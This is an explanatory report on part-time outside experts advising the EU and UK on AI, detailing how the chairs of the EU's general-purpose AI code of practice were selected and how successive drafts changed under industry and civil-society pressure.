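# Part-time expert roles advising the EU and UK governments on AI

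## What a part-time expert role is and which bodies use them

Someone in a part-time expert role is appointed to advise a government, or to draft a document for it, while keeping a main job elsewhere. The people who hold such roles on artificial intelligence (AI) include academics, lawyers, campaigners, company staff and specialists who test AI models. In the European Union, they advise the European Commission, the EU's executive, and lead the groups that write its codes of practice on AI. In the United Kingdom, they sit on advisory boards and expert groups, or advise a minister directly. They cannot fine companies or make rules, and any influence they have comes through officials and ministers, who can usually reject their advice.

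### Why governments ask outsiders

The most obvious reason to use part-time experts is a shortage of technical staff. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models, competes for engineers with the companies it supervises. According to Transformer's 2025 news report *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, the office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 a year, lightly taxed, when technical workers at top AI companies could easily earn seven figures. Commission staff must also be EU citizens, and hiring takes several months, so some applicants accept other jobs first. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still vacant in autumn 2025. Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, had the job by August 2026, when the Commission published the notice *Commission starts enforcing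 AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

In July 2026, a Commission official told Soares that the EU AI Office had 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the compliance and safety units alone needed at least 200 people, nearly three times the 72 they had in July 2026. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI law, calls on the Commission to give the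 office enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but it does not specify a number.

Outside experts can provide some of the expertise that a regulator cannot hire as staff. A professor who would never move to Brussels on a Commission salary may agree to spend a few days on a question close to her research, and an advisory panel can admit some people whose nationality rules them out of a staff post. But someone with another job cannot run an investigation day to day, so the regulator still needs its own staff.

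The UK's experience suggests that staff shortages only partly explain the use of outside advisers on AI. British ministers appoint them even though the government has its own research body on risks from advanced AI, the AI Security Institute. The institute had about 250 employees in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, Transformer reported. It could pay more than the usual civil service rates, and it recruited from nearly all nationalities for many technical roles. It started with £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the AI Office.

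A second motive is independence. Much of the knowledge about the most capable models sits inside the companies that make them, and a regulator that relies on a company's account of its own model has no check on that account. Government staff can supply a check, but they answer to a management and ultimately to politicians, who may have reasons to want a particular result. An outsider with a secure job elsewhere has less to lose by reporting something unwelcome to either side. This is the reasoning behind the rules for the EU's Scientific Panel, a body of independent experts, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025): members must have no job or contract with an AI provider that could affect their independence. (A provider, in EU law, is a company or other body that develops an AI model or system and puts it on the market.)

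It is hard to find advisers who are both expert and independent, because people who know large models well have often worked for the companies that build them or taken research money from them. An adviser's main job frees them from relying on the government, but it also gives them an interest of their own. An academic whose laboratory depends on a company's grants is no more independent than a government official.

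Governments also want consent from the people a policy will affect, especially where they cannot compel anyone. Under the AI Act, a code of practice is a voluntary document setting out how companies can show that they meet their legal duties. Companies may decline to sign, as Soares notes Meta did with the code for general-purpose AI, but they have less reason to refuse if they had a say in the text. A seat on an advisory body also lets someone speak for small firms, patients or musicians, who may have no regular contact with a regulator. A seat still falls well short of consent, because its holder can lose the argument and officials can then cite the consultation in support of the result.

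The AI Act separates scientific advice from stakeholder input, meaning input from anyone with a commercial or other interest in how the law works out. One of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the legal articles) assigns the scientific community to a panel and stakeholder input to a separate forum, according to the unofficial online copy at SpringLex. This separation is sensible because an expert who speaks for an industry can be frank and useful without being neutral, and the Commission can weigh that advice properly only if it knows whether the expert represents an interest.

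### How the role differs from a job, a secondment or a contract

The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) describes ordinary employment, the alternative to a part-time expert role. The Commission sought about 40 contract agents for 2027, among them technology specialists, lawyers and paralegals. Applicants had to be EU citizens and pass the EU's selection tests. The posts are in Brussels and last one year, extendable to six years in total. Technology specialists may evaluate models and join the case teams that investigate suspected breaches of the law. Because they are employees, a manager assigns their work and the institution is responsible for it.

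On a secondment, an employer lends a member of staff to a government for a fixed period, often full time. The person works under the government's direction and then returns to the employer. Under a consultancy contract, the government specifies a study or a set of tests and buys the finished product at an agreed price. Unless the contract names individuals, the government may have little concern about who does the work.

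The part-time expert fits none of these three descriptions. The government appoints a particular person or organisation, usually for a set term, for their judgement, including on matters that officials did not think to ask about. No official manages the expert as a head of unit manages staff. The distinction from consultancy is the least clear of the three, since some panels pay their members by the task. But a consultant owes the client a product, while an independent adviser also owes a duty to the public interest, which may mean telling the client that the question was a bad one.

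### Four kinds of role

Some experts are drafters, who write a text that others then adopt, change or reject. According to the European Commission, independent experts wrote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the Commission and the member states then assessed whether it was adequate. Writing the first version gives drafters an advantage, because people who want something different have to argue against existing text.

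An adviser appointed in a personal capacity does not represent an employer or other organisation and cannot send a substitute. The 60 members of the Scientific Panel serve on these terms. Because such advisers are appointed for their own knowledge and judgement, their outside interests matter a great deal, and changing jobs can end their appointment.

By contrast, nobody expects a member who represents an organisation to be neutral. CEN, one of the European standards bodies, is such a member, with a permanent seat on the Advisory Forum, the AI Act's stakeholder body. Protection against bias has to come from the mix of members, so the European Commission's text of *Article 67* requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests and, among commercial interests, between smaller and larger firms.

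Ministers also choose some advisers themselves. In 2025 the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, took advice on AI from Jade Leung, a former OpenAI employee whom the AI Security Institute had hired. British ministers can fill some roles by personal choice, outside the regulated process for public appointments, through what the government calls direct ministerial appointments. Such advisers may have no committee supporting them and no statute describing their task, but they have access to the minister for as long as they keep the minister's confidence.

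These kinds of role partly overlap. A drafter may also serve in a personal capacity, and a minister may choose the members of an expert group as well as a single adviser. One person can hold two roles at once, with different rules for each.

### The EU's AI Act and the bodies around it

Most of the European roles exist because of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. Most of the Act concerns AI systems, meaning products put to some use, and sorts them by risk. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the Act bans nine practices, including social scoring, and classes uses such as sorting job applications and credit scoring as high-risk. Chatbots and deepfakes are subject to transparency rules, and most other systems pose little or no risk.

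Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, which can do many kinds of task and go into many products. Ranking risk by use does not suit these models well, because a developer cannot know everything that others will build on its model. Every provider must document its model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models, those that may pose systemic risk, must also notify the European Commission, then assess and reduce the risks. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumed that a model belonged in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk of large-scale harm in the EU, and the Commission's examples include chemical and biological incidents,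 cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over an AI system. The Act leaves much of the detail of how providers should meet these extra duties to the code of practice, so the job of drafting the code mattered.

The AI Office supervises these models across the EU. According to the European Commission, its powers include evaluating models, requesting information and applying sanctions. It can also order corrective measures. The Office also supervises some AI systems, mainly those developed by the provider of the underlying general-purpose model. The 2026 amendments extended this to systems whose underlying model comes from a different provider in the same business group, and to systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines.

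Member states have their own body, the AI Board, which coordinates how they apply the Act and advises on guidelines and draft implementing rules. The European Commission's text of *Article 65* gives each state one representative, for a three-year term that can be renewed once. One of the representatives chairs the Board, and the AI Office provides the secretariat and attends without a vote. Board members represent governments, so they are not outside experts in the sense used here.

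National market surveillance authorities, the regulators that check whether products on sale comply with the law, still oversee most AI systems. *Article 70*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires each state to designate at least one for AI, along with a notifying authority, which approves and monitors the bodies that certify products. The European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* still marks some designations as awaiting final adoption. Market surveillance authorities may ask the Scientific Panel for help, which could matter a good deal to a small country with few AI specialists.

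The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The Commission's powers to enforce those rules began on 2 August 2026. In the year between, providers had legal duties but could not be fined under the Act for neglecting them, because the article on fines for model providers did not apply until the later date, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The 2026 amendments postponed the main rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest but did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

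### The British bodies

In the UK, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has the main responsibility for AI policy. Its AI Security Institute, launched in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025, studies and tests advanced models. When Transformer compared the institute with the EU's AI Office in 2025, the UK had no equivalent of the AI Act to enforce. So while outside experts in Brussels often advise on how to apply an existing law, at a point in the procedure that the law fixes, those in London are more likely to advise on what the policy should be and whether there should be a law.

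### Four questions to ask of any role

Titles such as "chair", "adviser" and "panel member" are a poor guide to what someone can do. Four questions are more useful.

1. Who chooses the expert? An open call with published criteria lets in people whom officials have never met. A minister's own choice is quicker and may secure a better hearing, but it gives outsiders less to check.

2. Which interests must the expert give up, and which need only a declaration? A declaration of interests is a form listing jobs, funding, investments and family ties that could affect a person's advice. Its purpose is to expose conflicts of interest, meaning interests that compromise independent advice or could reasonably appear to. An outright bar removes the conflict, and with it some of the people who know the companies best.

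3. How much time does the work take, and does anyone pay for it? Unpaid work favours people whose employers will cover the hours. A large company can usually spare someone, and a small charity often cannot.

4. Who has the last word on the advice? Officials may rewrite a draft, or receive an opinion and do nothing with it. Much depends on whether they must give reasons, and on whether the original advice is public, since otherwise nobody outside can tell what they changed.

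## How the chairs of the general-purpose AI code were chosen

Five chairs and eight vice-chairs, all outside experts, led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The AI Office picked them through an open call and announced their names on 30 September 2024, the day the plenary first met. The AI Act allows independent experts, campaign groups, companies and academics to support the drafting of a code, but it does not mention chairs, so the AI Office wrote its own rules for selecting them.

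### The call for applicants

According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page, the AI Office launched the call on 30 July 2024, two days before the AI Act entered into force. Applications closed on 25 August, so candidates had less than four weeks to apply.

The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* invited companies, campaign groups, academics and others to join a plenary, an online assembly that would comment on successive drafts of the code. It also invited academics and other independent experts to volunteer as chair or vice-chair of one of the plenary's four working groups. Only individuals could volunteer for these roles. Unlike the rules for AI Office staff, the call set no nationality condition.

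Each candidate sent a CV and declared any direct or indirect interests related to drawing up the code. The AI Office would judge candidates on expertise, ability to do the job, and independence. Candidates could show expertise through publications, degrees, research projects or professional experience in the subject of any of the four groups. Ability meant experience of similar work, such as summarising comments from many stakeholders or moderating large discussions. Candidates also had to be available from September 2024 to April 2025.

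The call attached no weights to these criteria, and they did not include geography or gender. Both appeared two months later in the Commission's announcement of the appointments, which said the selection criteria "prioritised expertise, independence, and ensuring geographical diversity and gender balance" (reprinted by the news site IEU Monitoring, 2024). Lacourt (2024) gives much the same list in *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* and adds experience. EU institutions routinely try to balance countries and sexes when they fill posts, so experienced candidates probably expected this. But neither the call nor the announcement explains how the AI Office weighed these aims against expertise, and an outsider cannot tell whether geography or gender ever decided who got a place.

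### The independence rule for chairs and for participants

The call barred chairs from holding any interest, financial or otherwise, that "could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". Chairs also had to commit to acting independently and in the public interest.

The wording is broad, and the AI Office gave no detail on how it would apply the rule. The call listed no excluded employers, set no limit on shareholdings and required no waiting period after a job at an AI company. A professor whose laboratory takes research money from a model provider could have read the rule as either allowing or excluding them. The AI Office had to decide such cases itself, using the declarations. It reserved the option of publishing the appointees' declarations and CVs.

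Ordinary participants faced no independence test at all. The European AI Office asked them instead for a connection to the subject, and the proof varied by group:

- Model providers had to show existing or planned operations in the EU, for example by already offering a model there.
- Companies that build on other firms' models, and industry associations, had to show EU operations and a legitimate interest in the code.
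- Campaign groups and rightsholders' organisations needed a presence in the EU, a legitimate interest, and evidence that they represented the people they spoke for.
- Academics and other experts needed expertise in at least one of the code's topics. They could live anywhere, and they took part as individuals.

Every organisation also had to be in the Transparency Register, the EU's public list of lobbyists.

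So a company could help shape a document that the AI Office would later use to judge it. Providers also had their own workshops with the chairs. The label "independent expert" also meant less for plenary members than for chairs. The chairs drafted the code and plenary members only commented on it, but the law firm Steptoe (2024) announced that one of its partners, Anne-Gabrielle Haie, who advises clients on digital regulation, had become an independent expert in the group "in charge of drafting" the code.

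The looser rule was reasonable for people whose job was to argue a case, but it made the process rely heavily on the chairs, the only outsiders with a duty to be impartial.

### The argument over who should lead

In *Pivotal moment for EU AI regulation*, published in late August 2024 during the selection, Kai Zenner and Cornelia Kutterer urged the AI Office to choose chairs on merit and to look beyond Europe. Zenner ran the office of Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, and had worked on the AI Act negotiations. Kutterer was managing director of the consultancy Considerati and an adviser to the non-profit SaferAI. She later took part in the plenary as an expert, according to *AI Regulation Chair Contribution to Commission's GPAI Code of Practice*.

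Zenner and Kutterer expected the chairs and vice-chairs to have a lot of influence as the "de facto pen holders" of the code. They looked to the EU's code of practice on disinformation as a precedent. Many reviewers of its first version, from 2018, thought the companies had promised too little. The Commission then pressed for more, brought in civil society and pushed the participants to appoint an independent academic as chair. Zenner and Kutterer concluded that the AI code's credibility would also depend on the independence of the people leading it.

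They defined merit as strong technical, socio-technical or governance expertise on general-purpose models, combined with practical experience of running committees at European or international level. They accepted that the AI Office would have to consider country and gender, and they wanted strong EU representation. But many leading specialists in AI safety worked outside the EU, and the Act requires a code to take international approaches into account. They also argued that well-known foreign experts would lend the code legitimacy and make it easier for non-EU companies to accept it.

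The strongest of these arguments is that experts were scarce. The field was small and new, and a rule limiting the role to people working in the EU would have excluded much of it. The tactical argument is more speculative, because a company deciding whether to sign may care far more about its costs and legal exposure than about the drafters' reputation.

The two writers had expected the appointments in mid-September, but none were made then. On 24 September Bertuzzi (2024), in *EU lawmakers question commission's selection of chairs responsible for AI models' code*, reported that a change in the Commission's leadership might have disrupted the process. By then three members of the European Parliament had asked the Commission in writing how it was selecting the chairs, and how those chairs could deliver an adequate code in so little time. Kroet (2024), in *European Commission appoints 13 experts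 to draft AI Code*, named the three as Voss, Svenja Hahn and Kim van Sparrentak, who belonged to different political groups.

The three also raised the question of international expertise, according to Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice*. They probably worried that the Commission would appoint too few people from abroad, since Zenner worked for Voss.

The Commission had still not replied when it announced the names. Parltrack's *6 Written questions of Axel VOSS* includes a question about the appointment of the chairs and vice-chairs dated 5 December 2024, more than two months after the appointments and too late to affect them. It may be the September question, registered late, or a second one.

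### The thirteen appointees

The table follows the Commission's announcement, with each person's country as given there and their main post in September 2024.

| Working group | Role | Name and country | Post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency and copyright | Co-chair (transparency) | Nuria Oliver, Spain | Director, ELLIS Alicante Foundation |
| | Co-chair (copyright) | Alexander Peukert, Germany | Law professor, Goethe University Frankfurt |
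| | Vice-chair (transparency) | Rishi Bommasani, US | Society lead at Stanford University's research centre on AI models |
| | Vice-chair (copyright) | Céline Castets-Renard, France | Law professor, University of Ottawa |
| 2. Risk identification and assessment | Chair | Matthias Samwald, Austria | Associate professor, Medical University of Vienna |
| | Vice-chair | Marta Ziosi, Italy | Postdoctoral researcher, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative |
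| | Vice-chair | Alexander Zacherl, Germany | Independent systems designer |
| 3. Technical risk mitigation | Chair | Yoshua Bengio, Canada | Professor, Université de Montréal; scientific director, Mila |
| | Vice-chair | Daniel Privitera, Italy and Germany | Executive director, KIRA Center, Berlin |
| | Vice-chair | Nitarshan Rajkumar, Canada | PhD candidate, University of Cambridge |
| 4. Internal risk management and governance | Chair | Marietje Schaake, Netherlands | Fellow, Stanford University |
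| | Vice-chair | Markus Anderljung, Sweden | Adjunct fellow, Center for a New American Security |
| | Vice-chair | Anka Reuel, Germany | PhD candidate, Stanford University |

Three of the thirteen, Bommasani, Bengio and Rajkumar, were not EU nationals. But eight of the thirteen held posts at institutions in the United States, Britain or Canada, including three at Stanford. Five of the thirteen were women, including two of the five chairs.

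Zenner and Kutterer got most of what they had asked for. Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, was one of the best-known foreign experts the AI Office could have found. Schaake had spent ten years in the European Parliament and sat on the UN's advisory body on AI, which fits Zenner and Kutterer's wish for people who knew how committees work. Some of the vice-chairs were much earlier in their careers, and Rajkumar and Reuel were still doctoral students. Three of the people leading work on the EU code had previously worked for the British government. Rajkumar had already advised a secretary of state and co-founded the UK's AI Safety Institute, Zacherl had helped build the institute's technical teams, and Anderljung had been seconded to the Cabinet Office.

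None of the thirteen biographies lists a current job at a model provider. Zacherl had previously worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but the independence rule did not forbid this. The biographies leave out shareholdings and most research funding, which a declaration of interests is meant to disclose.

The AI Office had planned for one chair to coordinate all four groups and keep their texts consistent, but it never appointed anyone to that role.

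Criticism of the people chosen was fairly mild and concerned their nationality and mandate more than their competence. A contributor to the legal site Verfassungsblog (April 2025) complained that the process lacked structured rules, transparency and democratic safeguards, and that the coordinating experts included "some non-Europeans". The objection about nationality is weak, because ten of the thirteen were EU citizens and no chair could give the code legal effect. The AI Office and the AI Board had to assess it first.

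The complaint about the lack of rules is stronger. An EU regulation governs how standards bodies draft technical standards, but nothing comparable governs a code of practice. The AI Office wrote the criteria, judged the applicants and appointed the chairs, and the Act gave nobody else a say. In its announcement, the Commission defended the choice of chairs by saying that their mix of specialisms would ensure attention to technical, legal and governance questions, but it did not address the lack of outside scrutiny.

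### Pay and hours

The European AI Office did not pay the chairs, vice-chairs or plenary participants for their work, and made this clear in its call for applications. It told candidates to expect "weekly time commitments and intensive working periods" for about eight months, but did not give a number of hours.

There is no public figure for the hours any of the thirteen worked. They all signed a confidentiality declaration that bars them from disclosing details of the drafting until July 2030 without the AI Office's written approval. Peukert did publish his meetings as co-chair. Goethe University Frankfurt's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert* gives the date, place, organisation and subject of each one, including a conference talk in Munich in November 2024. The list shows who had access to him, but not how much time he spent reading and writing.

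The timetable shows roughly how much work the chairs had. They had to turn nearly 430 submissions from an initial consultation into a first draft by 14 November 2024. The second draft came out five weeks later, on 19 December. According to the European Commission, working-group meetings followed in the week of 13 January 2025. Workshops with providers and a meeting with an AI Board subgroup took place the week after, and a summary plenary was held on 27 January. Participants could also send written comments on each draft. The third draft appeared on 11 March, and another round of meetings began within days. The AI Office had planned to finish in April, but the work went on until July. A chair with a full-time post must have had to set aside a good part of it in the busiest weeks.

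Most of the appointees worked at universities or research institutes, which in effect paid for the drafting. Zacherl, an independent designer, had no such employer listed. It is unknown how many qualified people did not apply because they could not spare the time.

The Commission paid the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, to help the AI Office with the process. All three had links to model providers, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. Microsoft had chosen Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant. Accenture, a partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had bought Intellera in April 2024. Corporate members of CEPS, including Apple, Google and Meta, paid it between €15,000 and €30,000 a year.

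In June 2025 the two groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU institutions. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that they argued Wavestone and Intellera had a direct commercial interest in the rules. The Commission's tender terms ruled out contractors with conflicting interests that might harm their work. But Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom Corporate Europe Observatory consulted, thought such ties did not automatically amount to a conflict of interest, though they could still be a political problem.

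How much the ties mattered depends on what the contractors did. Insiders told the campaigners that much of the work was administrative, such as preparing meetings and managing communications, but that the contractors also reviewed or summarised written comments for use in the drafting. The ties matter more for the work on comments, because unpaid chairs with other jobs had little time to check a summary against hundreds of original submissions. Wavestone would not tell the campaigners which tasks the contractors did, citing its customers' privacy.

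## What the chairs of the general-purpose AI code wrote and who changed it

The chairs and vice-chairs wrote three public drafts of the code before the final text came out in July 2025, about two months after the AI Act's deadline of 2 May. They took comments on each draft from companies, campaign groups, academics and member states. Comparing the drafts shows which objections succeeded, though the reasons are often harder to determine.

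### The drafting rounds

| Draft | Published | Comments closed | Written submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 354 |
| Second | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 336 |
| Third | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | No separate figure |

Lacourt reported that before the first draft, the chairs had the responses to the AI Office's initial consultation and had heard from model providers at a workshop on 23 October 2024. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) was 36 pages long, and the chairs admitted it was light on detail. They included boxes of open questions, such as who would count as a suitable outside evaluator, to steer comments towards points they had not settled.

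Each working group met once in the week after publication, and the chairs reported the main points to the plenary on 22 November. Nearly 1,000 people could follow these meetings, but under the plan in the European Commission's *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), only a selection of them would speak. The rest could ask questions and respond in "interactive ways", which in practice included polls.

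The chairs met member states and members of the European Parliament separately. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) lists three meetings: with the AI Board's steering group on general-purpose AI on 27 November, the full Board on 10 December and a parliamentary working group on 11 December. The second draft came out eight days after the last meeting, so Parliament's comments can have had little effect on it.

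In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs added sample performance indicators, many of them percentage targets. They also followed many provisions with a short note on what they had changed and what kind of respondent had asked for it. These notes are the best public evidence of who influenced the text, although they refer to "providers" or "stakeholders" and not to particular companies. The chairs warned readers not to read too much into unchanged passages, which they might not have got to yet.

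The third draft was due in the week of 17 February but was not published until 11 March, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission finally publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs dropped the performance indicators and cut the commitments from 21 to 18, 16 of which applied only to models with systemic risk. The chairs also planned extra workshops for civil society and for firms that build on other companies' models, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

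The chairs then finished the text in private, without another round of public comment. The European Commission counts more than 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops over the whole process. If the submissions total includes the 427 responses to the initial consultation, nearly 500 submissions came in after the second round.

### The list of systemic risks

A company that signs the code's safety chapter must assess its most capable models for every risk the code lists as systemic, but it has more freedom to decide whether other risks matter. This gave companies good reason to want a short list and campaigners good reason to want a long one.

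The chairs began with six risks:

- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over AI models
- the use of models to automate AI research
- large-scale persuasion and manipulation
- large-scale illegal discrimination

Large-scale invasions of privacy and harm to other fundamental rights appeared only as further risks that companies "may" identify. The chairs asked respondents how the code should deal with AI-generated child sexual abuse material and with intimate images made without consent.

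Some respondents disliked the whole approach. Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, argued in *EU AI Act*, its reply to the first draft, that work on the listed risks would draw resources away from risks supported by more recent evidence.

In the second draft the chairs kept discrimination on the list but merged automated AI research into "loss of human oversight", which left five risks. They also created a weaker category of risks that companies only had to consider, which included privacy, surveillance and child sexual abuse material. In a box inserted at this point, the AI Office noted that systemic risk had to mean the same thing for all providers, including those that did not sign the code. The list might therefore belong in the Office's guidelines, it said, in which case the chairs would no longer control it.

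Google and Microsoft asked in identical words for discrimination to be moved to the weaker category, in papers they submitted to member states and that Corporate Europe Observatory saw. The chairs moved it in the third draft, which required a signatory to look into discrimination only if it could reasonably foresee the risk and the risk was specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

The order of events suggests that the lobbying worked, but the companies also had a serious legal argument. Under the EU AI Act, a systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Discrimination arguably fails this test, because a much weaker model can reject job applicants unfairly. But the same definition covers foreseeable harm to fundamental rights, and the Act's *Recital 110* includes the spread of discriminatory content among its examples. The chairs had pointed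 out in the second draft that one biased model can pass its bias on to many products. This shows that the harm could be large, but not that only advanced models cause it.

Eight current and former members of the European Parliament protested to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. Some had helped to shape the Act, Fortune (2025) reported. They objected to using a code for "completely reinterpreting and narrowing a legal text", according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). Civil society groups also wrote to Virkkunen, arguing that the third draft made protection against rights abuses voluntary.

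They won back part of what they had lost. The final list, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, has four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The chairs did not restore discrimination to the list, but they made fundamental rights one of five types of risk that every signatory must consider when it looks for further systemic risks, with non-discrimination, privacy and child sexual abuse material as examples. A company can still conclude that none of these is systemic for its model, and outsiders would find that hard to contest because the company has to publish at most a summary of its assessment.

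### Outside evaluation of models

Most testing of advanced models happens inside the companies that build them. In the first draft, the chairs proposed that companies ensure "sufficient independent expert testing" before releasing a model with systemic risk. The AI Office or other outside evaluators could do this testing. The chairs left open when it would be unnecessary and how the code should account for a still-immature evaluation industry.

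The chairs explained in their note on the second draft that respondents disagreed about testing. Providers thought that there were too few qualified evaluators and that the testing might be unnecessary and burdensome. They also feared that a testing requirement would in effect prevent release until an outsider had given approval. Other respondents wanted compulsory testing, some of them in a stricter form than the chairs had proposed. Pulse Z reported that a coalition including the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote to the chairs to ask for mandatory independent checks and more time to examine risky systems before release.

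In December the chairs compromised by requiring outside assessment only for risks where a company could not show that its model added nothing beyond the risk from models already on the EU market, or where it lacked the expertise to judge. A company that searched in good faith and found no qualified assessor could rely on its own staff. Companies could also reject an assessor's conclusions if they recorded the disagreement in their report to the AI Office. The chairs also eased the first draft's requirement that providers send their safety reports to the AI Office before release. The second draft let providers send them at release, because providers had worried that an earlier deadline implied they needed permission.

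In March the chairs moved partway back towards their first position, requiring independent assessment of every model with systemic risk unless the model was "sufficiently safe". The British trade association techUK (2025) named the need for external experts as one of the draft's important features.

That rule survived into the final text with two exceptions, both narrower than they first appear:

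- A company may skip outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as an accepted reference model, which can be one of its own. But the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant tests, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. A company that releases its most capable model yet will rarely qualify.
- A company may also go ahead if it fails to find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, for example a public call lasting 20 working days. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

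The chairs also wrote that an evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company, and that the company must provide adequate access, information and time. The text gives at least 20 working days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. The independence requirement is difficult in practice because there are few companies to evaluate, and an evaluator may come to rely on fees from one or two of them.

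The final code gives no outsider a veto over developing or releasing a model. The first draft would have required companies to set out when such decisions would need input or authorisation from outside, including from the AI Office. The final text requires them to describe whether outside input affects these decisions and, if so, how. Outside testing stayed in the code, but the providers defeated anything that looked like prior approval.

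### What the chairs could not decide

The chairs could not change the Act, even where they thought it worked badly. They wrote the safety chapter assuming that only 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. But in their closing statement they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold or give companies a quick way to contest the presumption of systemic risk. According to the European Commission, the threshold had not changed by July 2026.

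The Commission also left several questions to its own guidelines, including what counts as a general-purpose model, when such a model poses systemic risk, and which company is the provider if one firm modifies another's model. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* noted that these guidelines were still unpublished when the code came out in July 2025. Companies unsure whether the code concerned them had to wait eight days for the guidelines, until 18 July. The Commission also wrote the template for summaries of training data, which mattered a great deal to authors and publishers.

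The finished code had no official standing until the AI Office and the AI Board had assessed whether it was adequate. The Commission and the Board approved it in August 2025, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* (2025). The quick approval is not surprising, since the AI Office had organised the drafting and the chairs had met the member states repeatedly during it. Officials who dislike a provision can usually get it changed more easily during drafting than by rejecting the whole text at the end, though it is not known how often they did so with this code.

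In their closing statement, the chairs of the safety chapter called for things that a code could not deliver. They wanted regular updates, for instance every two years, and the Commission has since promised a review at least that often. They also wanted 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit, which had 38 in July 2026.

### Who signed

The code is voluntary, so companies could refuse to sign it, and they used this as leverage during the drafting. Early in 2025, Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on whether it would take part. One campaigner told Corporate Europe Observatory that the drafters did not want to give companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign".

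A day after the code was published, Meta, Google and OpenAI had not decided whether to sign, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector’s major players*. By 30 July 2025, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had committed to signing and Meta had refused, according to a drafting participant's web page, *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. Amazon also signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which imposes the heaviest duties, and not the chapters on transparency and copyright.

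Meta and xAI must still obey the Act and show by other means that they meet the duties covered by the parts of the code they did not sign. For signatories, the AI Office promised to focus on whether they keep to the code, which should make enforcement more predictable. It also said that until August 2026 it would treat a signatory that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. That period has ended, and the Commission can now fine both signatories and non-signatories. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

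Signing the code does not give a company immunity. The chairs wrote in each draft that following the code would not be conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

### Complaints about the drafting

The most common complaint was that model providers had better access than anyone else. Corporate Europe Observatory found that they had their own workshops with the chairs, and that US firms made up nearly half of the companies reported to be on the invitation list. About 350 other organisations were limited to large online meetings, where participants could not unmute themselves or write comments. They submitted questions in advance and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular.

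Google made the opposite complaint to the Commission, that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered model developers. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain described the arrangement as a possible compromise, because the Act did not oblige the AI Office to include civil society at all. There is a reasonable case for separate workshops, since providers know how their models work and a code that none of them signed would have been useless. The handling of the minutes is harder to defend, because people cannot answer a company's arguments without knowing what they were. In December 2024 the Commission promised to share the minutes with the whole plenary, but the campaigners' sources said in April 2025 that participants had not received them.

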